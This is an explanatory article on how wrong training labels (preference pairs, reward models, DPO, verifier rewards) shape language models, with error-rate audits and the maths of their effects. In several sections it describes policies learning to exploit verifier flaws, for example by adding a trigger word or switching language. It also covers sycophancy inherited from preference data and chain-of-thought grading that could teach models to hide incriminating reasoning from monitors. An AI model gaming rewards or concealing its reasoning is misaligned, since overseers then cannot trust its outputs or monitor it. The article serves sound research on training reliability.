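# What to do when oversight labels already used in training prove wrong

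## How a label becomes part of a trained model

An oversight label is a judgement of an AI model's output that developers use in training. It can be a person's preference between two answers, a rating, a demonstration marked as good, or a pass or fail from an automatic grader. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get much of their behaviour from such labels. Some labels are wrong, and developers may discover this only after training a model on them. A label is called retracted if its maker no longer stands by it, whether or not anyone knows the right answer. A retracted label that has a correct replacement is called a corrected label.

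Deleting a retracted label from a dataset does not change a model that has already learned from it. During training, each label causes small changes to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and the changes from different labels add up in the same weights. A developer's remaining options for dealing with a bad label depend on which stages of training used it and what came after them.

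### Demonstrations and preference pairs

The first stage, pretraining, needs no oversight labels. A network learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The resulting base model continues a user's text instead of answering it, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to the later stages of training. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Given the start of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B supplies the name and then continues with scraps of web text about executive orders and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, gives the name and the dates of the two terms and stops.

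Labels enter training with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers, and training raises the probability of each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The label here is the decision that the answer is good enough to imitate. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts at this stage, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The smaller of the family's two reasoning models learned from about 2.27 million demonstrations, mostly generated by other models.

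The next kind of label is the preference pair, two answers to one prompt with one marked as better. In an invented example, a user on the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. Answer *a* warns that the two drugs together raise the risk of bleeding and suggests asking a doctor. Answer *b* calls a normal dose harmless. An annotator marks *a* as better.

Annotators often judge more than two answers to a prompt. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine, and a ranking of *K* answers yields *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, or 6 to 36 in this case. One mistake can therefore produce several wrong labels. For example, an annotator who ranks the worst of nine answers first creates eight wrong pairs. Ouyang and colleagues also found that their annotators agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so a single wrong label is hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement.

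Models now do much of this judging. Lambert estimates that one human preference costs a dollar or more in 2026, and one from a strong model costs less than a cent. Ettinger and colleagues used no judge for their reasoning models. For each of 200,000 prompts, they labeled the answer from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B as better than the answer from Qwen3 0.6B, a model from the same family about one fiftieth the size. This rule is cheap and usually right, but it mislabels a pair whenever the small model gives the better answer.

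### Reward models and reinforcement learning

Annotators can compare only a tiny share of the answers a model might give. Developers therefore train a reward model, which learns from the pairs to score any answer. They usually start from the fine-tuned model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the reward *r*(*a*) of answer *a* to a given prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, connects rewards to preferences:

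$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, while a reward for *a* that is higher by 1 gives 0.73, and one higher by 2 gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change it. Training minimises the loss −log σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), averaged over all pairs in which the annotator marked *a* as better.

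Under this loss, a pair pushes the two rewards apart with a force of 1 − σ(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)), which is the probability that the reward model currently gives to the opposite verdict. The force is 0.12 when the model already ranks the pair as marked by a lead of 2, and 0.88 when the mark contradicts the model by the same margin. So if someone had marked the warfarin pair the wrong way round but similar pairs correctly, the wrong label would push harder than any one of the correct labels, and only the number of correct labels would limit its effect.

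In the reinforcement learning stage, the model in training, now called the policy, writes answers to fresh prompts. The reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Write π(*a*) for the probability that the policy gives to answer *a*, and π<sub>ref</sub>(*a*) for the probability under a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood after SFT. The usual objective, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state it, is to find the policy that maximises

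$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\,[\,r(a)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term penalizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to keep the policy producing the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

The InstructGPT team used 31,000 prompts at this stage, none of them with a human label. The annotator's verdict on warfarin influences training here only through the reward model, but it can affect how the model answers questions the annotator never saw, such as those about aspirin, herbal supplements or anything else the reward model scores in a similar way.

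### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the pairs themselves and needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known fact about the objective above: the policy that maximises it takes the reference probabilities and multiplies each by an exponential of the reward,

$$\pi(a) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\, e^{\,r(a)/\beta}$$

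where *Z* is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. The exponential can turn a small error in the rewards into a large change of behaviour. With β at 0.1, an undeserved lead of 0.2 for a bad answer multiplies its odds against the good one by e², about 7.4.

Solving the same equation for the reward gives *r*(*a*) = β log(π(*a*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*a*)) + β log *Z*. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for one prompt, so the awkward *Z* cancels. What remains is a loss written entirely in terms of the policy:

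$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)} \;-\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \right)$$

Each step of training raises the probability of the answer marked better and lowers that of the other, so a reversed label makes the worse answer more likely and the better one less likely. The weighting works as it does in a reward model. At the start, the policy equals its reference, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has the same weight. As training proceeds, pairs lose weight if the policy already ranks them as marked and gain weight if their labels contradict its ranking.

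In preference training, the label marking which answer is better matters at least as much as the text of the answers. A development version of Ettinger and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3 on a set of benchmarks. Continued SFT on the better answers alone lowered that average to 64.5, while DPO on the same kind of answers, each paired with a worse one, raised it to 72.9. The useful information was in the contrast between the two answers, and a wrong label reverses that contrast.

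### Rewards from verifiers

For tasks with checkable answers, developers can use a verifier, a program or model that checks an answer and returns the reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, distinguish verifiers that compare a final answer with a reference, verifiers that run the answer (for example, by testing a program), and language models that act as judges. Olmo 3's developers used all three kinds. They checked mathematics and code automatically, and used a copy of Qwen3 32B to score each open-ended chat answer between 0 and 1.

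These labels come into being during training and in great numbers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report that introduced the most common method of this kind, describes sampling 64 answers to each question from a pool of about 144,000, so a single pass through the pool would call for 9.2 million scores. There the scores came from a reward model, but the method works the same way with a verifier. It samples a group of *G* answers to one prompt, collects their rewards, and computes for each answer a group-relative advantage:

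$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training then makes each token of an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose that two of eight answers are right and the verifier passes only those two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answers get an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. If the verifier also passes one wrong answer, the advantages of all eight change. The wrongly passed answer rises from −0.58 to 1.29, the two right answers fall to 1.29, and the five remaining answers fall to −0.77.

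Ettinger and colleagues subtract the mean but skip the division, because dividing gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always passes or nearly always fails. They also drop the penalty for moving away from the reference model, and report no ill effects. In either version, the model learns nothing from a group with identical rewards. Gupta and Joshi point out that the method amplifies whatever answers the verifier accepts, including wrong ones.

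### Four removes from the annotator

A label can thus end up in four places. In a dataset, it is a row that someone can look up, delete or reverse. In a reward model, it remains only as a shift in the scores of many answers. In a policy, it remains as a shift in what the model writes, and with DPO it gets there without passing through a reward model. The place furthest from the original label is text that the policy wrote and later models trained on.

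The policy also influences later reward models. Ouyang and colleagues describe a loop in which annotators compare answers from the current best policy, and those comparisons are used to train a new reward model and then a new policy. The iterative version of the method in *DeepSeekMath* retrains the reward model on the policy's latest answers mixed with 10% of older data, so an old label can affect training again.

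Developers now commonly train models on text written by models. According to Lambert, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 partly by sampling from an intermediate version of the model, filtering the output, and fine-tuning on about 800,000 of the examples. R1 then wrote many of the demonstrations used to train Olmo 3. If bad labels had caused a fault in R1, the fault could have reached Olmo 3 through those demonstrations, and the Olmo developers would have had no label of their own to retract.

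*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a trait passing into a model through data that never showed it. The trait is sycophancy, measured as how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 chat model, the rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO, and it stayed there through training on verifier rewards. Only 11 examples in the preference dataset had a user correcting a fact, and none showed a model giving in. The trait came from the pair of models that wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B, which supplied the preferred answers in much of the data, gives in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B, which supplied the rejected ones. Training on just those pairs produced a rate of 35%, while training on them with the labels reversed produced 0.6%. The experiment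 is evidence that preference data can pass on a trait in this way, but because it starts from models that already had the trait, it doesn't show how often the effects of wrong labels spread like this.

### The medical pairs, an invented example

In this invented example, a developer has 100,000 preference pairs, 5,000 of which concern medical questions. The guideline asks annotators to prefer the answer that tells the user when to see a doctor. Some annotators misread it as an instruction to mark such answers down as evasive, and they mislabel 3,000 of the medical pairs. All the other pairs are labeled correctly. Wrong labels therefore make up 3% of the whole dataset and 60% of its medical part.

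The developer trains a reward model on the pairs, trains a policy against it and releases the policy. Someone notices the misreading only after the release. If the warfarin pair is among the 3,000, *a* and *b* are swapped in every formula above, and the released model has learned to prefer the answer that calls ibuprofen harmless.

The developer has four options. It can leave the labels alone and accept their effect on the model. It can retrain, going back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the error and repeating the later training without the bad labels. It can edit the released model by machine unlearning, a family of methods that remove the influence of some data without full retraining. However, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had to apply unlearning to the reward model first, because a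 policy outputs single answers and contains no comparison to unlearn. Finally, the developer can reverse the 3,000 marks and train the released model further on the corrected pairs.

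## What it means for a label to be wrong

A label is wrong only relative to a standard, which the developer sets. Gupta and Joshi compare the reward a verifier gives with the reward its designer intends, and count any difference as an error. They add that deciding which reward is intended is itself a choice. Likewise, a human label is wrong if it differs from the verdict that the developer's standard, correctly applied, gives on the text the developer wanted to judge.

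### Six hard cases

An annotator who means to choose the warfarin warning but clicks on the other answer has mislabeled the item, and would agree if asked. The annotators who misread the guideline about doctors would defend their labels, but those are wrong too, because the developer sets the standard. Auditors make the same kind of mistake. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from long-running conversations, had an independent model grade all 1,533 items a second time. It reran the audit because its first instruction to that model misdescribed some of the reference answers.

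A label can also become wrong because the standard changes. Suppose the developer once wanted a disclaimer on every health answer and now regards most disclaimers as clutter. An old label that prefers the answer with the disclaimer was right when the annotator made it but is wrong now. It counts as retracted, but checking the annotator's work would find no mistake, and every label made under the old rule is suspect. Standards can also change during an audit. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), seven students spent about two years inspecting a dataset of 400,000 labeled documents, and the project lead used the cases they were unsure about to find where the criteria needed revision.

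If two cardiologists understand the guideline and still disagree about a pair, the guideline doesn't settle the matter and neither verdict is an error. It makes sense to count such labels separately, as the RVL-CDIP team did with documents that stayed "unsure" after review. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a corrected version of a benchmark of questions about long documents, has roughly 95 entries where a capable system disagrees with the answer key and the reviewers could not prove the key wrong. The paper documents these entries and leaves them unchanged.

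When a solution reaches the right answer through faulty steps, labeling it a pass is wrong only if the developer wants the reasoning to be valid. Developers who care about the reasoning train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. For *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), annotators marked the first step that stated something incorrect or that made the right solution unreachable without undoing that step. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a cheaper method, in which a model completes the solution eight times from a given step and the step is labeled correct if any completion ends in the right answer. But a model can recover from a bad step, so this label records whether the model can still reach the right answer rather than whether the step is correct. Reward models trained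 on such labels were significantly worse at locating faulty steps than one trained on human labels.

A label can also be wrong because the grader scored text it was never meant to see. OpenAI has a policy against rewarding a model for its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, because the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. OpenAI's post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that some training runs graded this reasoning by accident. The company found no clear loss in its ability to monitor the models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar accident in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. These verdicts may have been accurate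 about the text, but they are still errors under the definition above because, under the developer's standard, that text should not have been graded at all. This also means that replacing them with different verdicts would not correct them.

### Retracted, corrected and partly found

Reversing a wrong mark on a preference pair does not always correct it, because both answers may be bad, and the reversed mark would then recommend the other bad answer. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) identified faulty training pairs in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They could reverse 2,890 of these pairs, but deleted another 974 because both answers were bad.

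A wrong label is harder to replace when it has more possible values. Some RVL-CDIP documents fit none of the dataset's categories, so no correct label exists for them. After an audit, *RealCompanion* regenerated 19 reference answers, cut an unsupported part from 129 more, rebuilt 30 items and withdrew 67. It also rechecked 108 answers and left them unchanged.

A developer can know that an error exists, and even how common it is, without knowing which labels it affects. In the medical example, if the developer had a list of everyone who misread the guideline and of every pair they labeled, it could identify all 3,000 wrong pairs. Without such records, it might check 200 of the 5,000 medical pairs at random and find 120 wrong. It could then estimate the error rate at 60%, give or take 7 percentage points, but the identified fraction (the share of all wrong labels that someone has found) would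 be only 120 out of 3,000, or 4%.

Estimating the rate of wrong labels takes far fewer checks than finding them all. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes a sampling method and tests it on 301,353 labeled words of news text, of which 1.2% have wrong labels. The method typically reached its target precision after 281 checks. A random sample of that size would contain three or four of the roughly 3,600 wrong labels.

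### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, give an exact definition of a random error. Its probability may depend on whether the answer is right, but on nothing else about the prompt or the answer:

$$P(\text{error} \mid \text{prompt}, \text{answer}, \text{correctness}) = P(\text{error} \mid \text{correctness})$$

An error is systematic if its probability also depends on some feature of the prompt or the answer. For their experiments, the team built random and systematic errors into a verifier for decimal sums. The random version flipped verdicts with a fixed probability. One systematic version rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark, and another rejected every correct answer written in English. Others accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the correct one, or any answer containing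 a chosen word such as "Certainly".

Random errors keep the same rate throughout training because the policy doesn't affect them, while systematic errors become more or less common as the policy changes its answers. With the verifier that accepted near misses, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose to almost 100% within about 50 steps.

An exploitable error is a systematic error that rewards bad answers and that the policy can learn to trigger. Gupta and Joshi add that the policy must produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The same verifier flaw can therefore be exploitable by one model and harmless with another that never produces the trigger. When a verifier wrongly rejects good answers, the policy has nothing to exploit, but it may learn to avoid the rejections. For example, policies trained with a verifier that rejected English began answering in Chinese.

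Some systematic errors are hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) finds that wrong passes from unit tests, small programs that check other programs, are persistent and tied to particular tasks. The policy can't use a gap in one task's tests to pass the tests for another. Gupta and Joshi report that, with leaky tests for simple Python problems, wrong passes did not increase over 800 training steps.

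The mislabeled medical pairs contain a systematic error that recurs when an answer advises seeing a doctor. The error is probably exploitable, because any policy can learn to leave that advice out. Step labels inferred from completions also contain systematic errors. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) shows analytically that these errors depend on the model that writes the completions.

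### How often verifiers are wrong

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. Their rates have different denominators:

$$\mathrm{FPR} = P(\text{accepted} \mid \text{answer wrong}), \qquad \mathrm{FNR} = P(\text{rejected} \mid \text{answer right})$$

A preference pair needs only one error rate, because its mark can be wrong in only one way.

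These rates are easy to confuse with other shares, such as the share of a checker's rejections that are mistaken. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, sampled four answers to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and collected 226,000 that a rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models regraded these, and an answer counted as right only if both accepted it. By that test, 87,000 of the rejected answers, or 38.5%, were right, and a manual check of 200 of them found one mistake. The abstract presents 38.5% as a share of all responses, but it is a share of rejections. The false-negative rate also depends on how many right answers the checker accepted. If it accepted 700,000, which is plausible with about a million answers, the rate was 87,000 out of 787,000, or 11%.

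In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared three widely used rule-based checkers with GPT-4o's grades, which nearly always matched human grades on a sample of 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were right, but the checkers also rejected 14% of right answers on average. They rejected 22% on a harder dataset and more than 40% on general science questions, and the rate rose with the strength of the model writing the answers. Most of these failures come from trivial differences. Xu and colleagues list language, formatting and notation as the main causes, and Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same mathematically equivalent rewrites.

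Model judges more often err in the other direction. Gupta and Joshi collected these rates from several studies:

| Verifier | Tested on | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language model | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Weak model judging by a rubric | Medical answers | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak model judging by a rubric | Science answers | 19.8% | 4.4% |
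| AceMath-7B reward model | Answers with artificial errors | 2.0% | 39.2% |

The last row does not fit the pattern. The reference verdicts for the two rubric rows came from a panel of stronger models, so those rates measure disagreement with the panel. A judge's worst weakness may also not show up on ordinary test answers. When researchers submitted a single symbol or a stock opening phrase instead of an answer, Llama-3-70B accepted these submissions 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time.

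Unit tests can produce wrong labels by passing bad code or failing good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a review of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 programming tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. Model agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Some tests passed incomplete work. Others rejected good work. In one task, for example, the instructions showed one leading space but the hidden test required two. These tasks are used to evaluate models, but developers use the same kind of test to give rewards in training.

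All these rates come from fixed collections of answers, but a policy's answers keep changing during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. Its false-positive rate therefore rose from 32% to 83% with no change to the judge.

Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect about 20% of PRM800K, OpenAI's dataset of human labels for steps in mathematical solutions. This much-repeated figure has a weaker basis than the others. They took it from an earlier technical report, which cites a comment on GitHub. Ecosyste.ms' *openai/prm800k issues and pull requests*, an index of discussions about the dataset, lists the thread as "Question about the correctness of step-level rating". The figure may well be right, but it rests on a comment rather than a published audit. A similar share of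 step labels, about 20%, was removed from the 2022 word-problem dataset because annotators agreed too little or the problems were ambiguous, so that figure is not an error rate either.

### How often preference and safety labels are wrong

Early audits of safety data found modest error rates. *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used an automated method to find and fix label errors in 11 datasets for training harmless models, and the error rate averaged 6.16%. Most later estimates for human preference labels are higher. In *RLTHF* (2025), a trained model disagreed with 25% of the human labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a dataset of preferences between summaries. Disagreement with a model doesn't prove that a label is wrong, but training on the reversed labels gave better results than training on the originals, so the researchers concluded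 that they had corrected more labels than they had spoiled. If so, more than half of the disputed HH-RLHF labels were wrong, or more than 12.5% of the dataset.

Song and colleagues got a similar figure with a different method. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare pairs from HH-RLHF with similar pairs that had conflicting labels, and it flagged 14.9% of randomly chosen pairs as faulty. The faults ranged from unhelpful evasions to cases where the annotator had preferred a harmful instruction to a safe refusal.

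No human checked those verdicts, and the error count depends heavily on which models judge the labels. In the test portion of HH-RLHF, Gemini confirmed 191 errors. The count fell to 118 when at least one of two other models had to agree, and to 38 when both had to. An error rate near 15% is a reasonable working estimate for this dataset, but a stricter panel might produce one several times lower.

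Careful filtering can greatly reduce the rate of wrong labels, at least for simple verdicts. *ATBench* (2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 records of AI agents at work, each labeled safe or unsafe. After automatic filtering, five of its authors read every record and changed only five verdicts. They also made 165 corrections to finer labels, such as the source of the risk or the kind of failure.

Some preference labels are wrong even though no one misjudged an answer. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* examines Dolci, the 260,000 preference pairs behind the Olmo models. In one group of pairs, the preferred answer complies with a harmful request framed as fiction, while the rejected answer refuses. Another group taught models to offer links on sensitive topics, and nearly all the links were invented. Much of this data got its labels from the rule that the larger model's answer is better. The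 labels follow that rule correctly, but many are wrong by any standard the developers would endorse.

### How errors come to light, and why many stay hidden

Developers usually find such faults late. Goodfire describes them training on the data, running their tests, and then trying to work out from a few aggregate scores which pairs caused a problem. Sometimes the problem appears only once the model is in use. Outsiders also find errors when they can see the data. Besides the thread about step ratings, Ecosyste.ms lists one in which a PRM800K user asks about incorrect training data.

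Better tools also expose old mistakes. After releasing the affected models, OpenAI found with a new automated system that it had accidentally graded their reasoning. It also withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro to other developers after a review. OpenAI says stronger models now make it practical to inspect tests and answers in a depth that was until recently too expensive.

*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares methods for finding wrong preference labels in bulk. In one, a language model scores both answers, and the pair is flagged if the rejected answer scores higher. In another, six public reward models vote on each pair. In a third, the developer trains eight reward models on the dataset itself, averages how much higher they score the preferred answer than the rejected one, and flags the pairs with the smallest averages. This last method ranks the pairs but doesn't estimate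 how many labels are wrong, because the developer chooses in advance what percentage to flag.

A late search for wrong labels usually finds only some of them, because people look where they expect errors. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* reviewed questions that one system had answered confidently while scoring zero. This finds mistakes in an answer key efficiently but leaves the overall error rate unknown, as the paper acknowledges. OpenAI's engineers likewise reviewed the 286 flagged tasks but not the other 445. Song and colleagues flagged 5.3% of the HH-RLHF training pairs and identified 3,873 faulty ones. If the 14.9% rate holds for all 160,800 pairs, about 24,000 are faulty, and the search found only about one in six.

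Checking unflagged items helps estimate how many errors a search has missed. *RealCompanion* reports a check of 119 items that the auditing model had passed, none of which had a faulty reference answer. By a standard rule of thumb, zero errors in *n* random checks means the true error rate is probably below 3/*n*, here about 2.5%.

Any method that checks labels one by one will also miss some errors. Song and colleagues found a large group of faulty pairs in which the human's choice looks normal until it is compared with annotators' choices on similar pairs. Filters that score each pair individually missed over 99% of this group. Adding more model judges helps less than it should, because models tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that nine leading judges are equivalent to about two independent votes.

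Rewards from verifiers pose a harder problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that what a developer observes during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. A right answer and a wrongly accepted one both get a reward of 1, so a rising reward may mean that the policy is improving or that it has found a flaw in the verifier. To tell which, the developer needs information about correctness from outside the training run, such as an audit of sampled answers.

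## How much harm wrong labels do, and when they can be left alone

Most wrong labels stay in use because nobody has found them. Once a developer has found some, it must decide whether to keep a model that learned from them. The case for keeping it assumes that right labels outnumber wrong ones, so the model still learns the right preference. It also assumes that the errors slow learning without changing the end result, and that the policy cannot exploit them. If the developer chose a training loss that tolerates errors, the case assumes that this choice has already prevented part of the damage. Finally, it assumes that any remaining harm is limited to the subject of the wrong labels, and that tests of the model would have revealed the harm if it were large.

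Repair costs money and can do damage of its own, so wrong labels can be left alone even if the premises for doing so don't hold perfectly, as long as the remaining harm is smaller than the cost and damage of repair. But each premise fails under conditions that occur in practice.

### Right labels outnumber wrong ones

Suppose that a careful annotator would prefer answer *a* to answer *b* with probability *p*, and that a random error reverses the mark with probability *e*. The dataset then shows *a* as better either because the annotator preferred *a* and the mark survived, or because the annotator preferred *b* and the mark flipped:

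$$p_{\mathrm{obs}} = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = e + (1-2e)\,p$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

$$p_{\mathrm{obs}} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

When *e* is below one half, the factor 1 − 2*e* is positive, so the better answer still wins most comparisons. At one half the labels carry no information, and above one half the worse answer wins most comparisons.

Wrong labels can shrink the margin between two answers without changing which one ranks higher, and a policy responds to the margin. The table shows how a true preference of 0.9 changes with the label error rate, *e*. Its last column gives the number of labels needed to establish which of two nearly equal answers is better, as a multiple of the number needed with error-free labels. That multiple grows as 1/(1 − 2*e*)².

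| Flip rate *e* | Observed preference | Reward lead of *a* | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 2.20 | 1 |
| 3% | 0.88 | 1.96 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 0.74 | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 40% | 0.58 | 0.32 | 25 |
| 60% | 0.42 | −0.32 | order reversed |

Flips also shrink large leads more than small ones, because no observed preference rate can exceed 1 − *e*, where *e* is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20%, a lead of 2.2 falls to about 1.0 and a lead of 5 falls to about 1.4. If those were a good answer's leads over a mediocre answer and a dangerous one, and annotators never compared those two answers directly, the gap between them would shrink from 2.8 to about 0.3.

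In the medical example the overall flip rate is 3%, at which the table shows almost no loss. But the rate is 60% among the medical pairs and zero elsewhere, so a true preference of 0.9 on a medical question becomes

$$0.6 + (1 - 1.2) \times 0.9 = 0.42$$

and the reward model learns to score the worse answer higher. The 95,000 correct pairs on other subjects do not outvote the 3,000 wrong ones if the reward model can tell medical questions from the rest, which any modern language model can. They may still help a little. If annotators elsewhere rewarded caution, some of that preference could carry over to medicine. On the other hand, the calculation spreads the errors evenly over the medical pairs, when in fact they concentrate on pairs where one answer recommends a doctor. For those pairs the flip rate is probably above 60%.

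### Errors slow learning without changing where it ends

A similar calculation applies to a verifier that passes or fails each answer. A right answer earns an average reward of 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false-negative rate, and a wrong answer earns an average of FPR, the false-positive rate. The difference between the two averages is

$$J = 1 - \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FNR}$$

Statisticians know this quantity as Youden's index. If a share *s* of the policy's answers is right, the mean reward is FPR + *sJ*. Subtracting that mean, as group-relative training does, leaves an average advantage of

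$$(1-s)\,J \ \text{ for a right answer}, \qquad -s\,J \ \text{ for a wrong one}$$

A perfect verifier has *J* = 1, and an imperfect one multiplies both advantages by its *J*. On competition mathematics, the error rates in the table of verifiers above give a *J* of 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the language model.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this implies over a whole training run. They treat right and wrong answers as two populations competing for a fixed total probability. With *w* for the share of wrong answers, η for the learning rate and *S* for the standard deviation of the rewards, their equation is

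$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{S}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Every other factor on the right-hand side is positive, so the sign of *J* determines whether wrong answers become more or less common. When *J* is above zero, training makes wrong answers rarer until they disappear. When *J* is zero, the verifier passes right and wrong answers equally often, and the policy only drifts. When *J* is below zero, training makes wrong answers more common until they dominate.

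On this account, a verifier with *J* = 0.3 brings the policy to the same end point as a perfect one, but later, and the delay can be long. Without false negatives, the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/*t*², so halving it takes about 1.4 times the total steps run so far. With any fixed rate of false negatives, the share falls as 1/*t*, so halving it takes twice the total.

Rad and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming tasks and injected errors into the rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative, as the equation predicts. But a real training run stops after a fixed number of steps, here two passes through the data, and a policy that is still behind at that point ends up worse. Gupta and Joshi report that at *J* = 0.3, the policy solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most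 were false positives, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. Two verifiers with the same *J* can therefore do different amounts of harm, which the simple equation doesn't capture.

Some policies still learn well when many of their training rewards are wrong. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics problems with the rewards inverted for 40% of the questions, so that every right answer to those questions earned a failing reward. The model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when it trained with clean rewards.

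This result depends on how Lv and colleagues chose which questions would have their rewards reversed, so it supports leaving wrong labels alone less strongly than it seems to. They chose at random, so nothing in a question's text showed whether its reward was reversed. The policy therefore could not learn to be right on some questions and wrong on others, and the correct 60% outweighed the rest. The wrong medical labels, however, share a subject that a policy can recognise, so it could learn to be wrong on that subject alone.

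Even random errors can do serious damage. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same experiment at a flip rate of 30%, where *J* is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The survey reports other conditions that matter:

- Flipping all the rewards for up to 15% of questions kept a policy within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping 10% of individual answers cost 3.0 to 4.7 points. One reason may be that a single wrong reward shifts the advantages of the whole group. With groups of eight answers, a 10% flip rate puts at least one wrong reward into 57% of the groups.
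- In a set of runs with a fixed number of passes and a penalty for moving away from the reference model, random flips cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs left out clipping, a standard limit on how far one update can move the policy. Restoring it recovered about 6 points in a short test, so part of the damage came from the training setup.

Naturally occurring errors also do harm. Xu and colleagues, whose audit of rejected mathematics answers appeared above, trained one policy with the rule-based checker and another with the false negatives repaired. The first averaged 51.82, compared with 54.46 for the second. Many developers would accept a loss of 2.6 points rather than repeat a training run.

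### The policy cannot turn the errors to its advantage

*J* describes a verifier's errors on the answers the policy is writing now. If an error depends on a feature that the policy can add to its answers, *J* can change completely during training.

Suppose a verifier's only mistake is to pass every wrong answer that contains a certain word. At the start, 40% of the policy's answers are right, and 1% of the wrong ones contain the word. The false-positive rate is 1% and *J* is 0.99, so an audit would find the verifier almost perfect. But an answer with the word always earns 1, while an answer without it earns 0.4 on average, so training makes the word more common. Once every wrong answer contains it, the false-positive rate is 100% and *J* is 0. Right and wrong answers then earn the same reward, so training no longer favors right ones.

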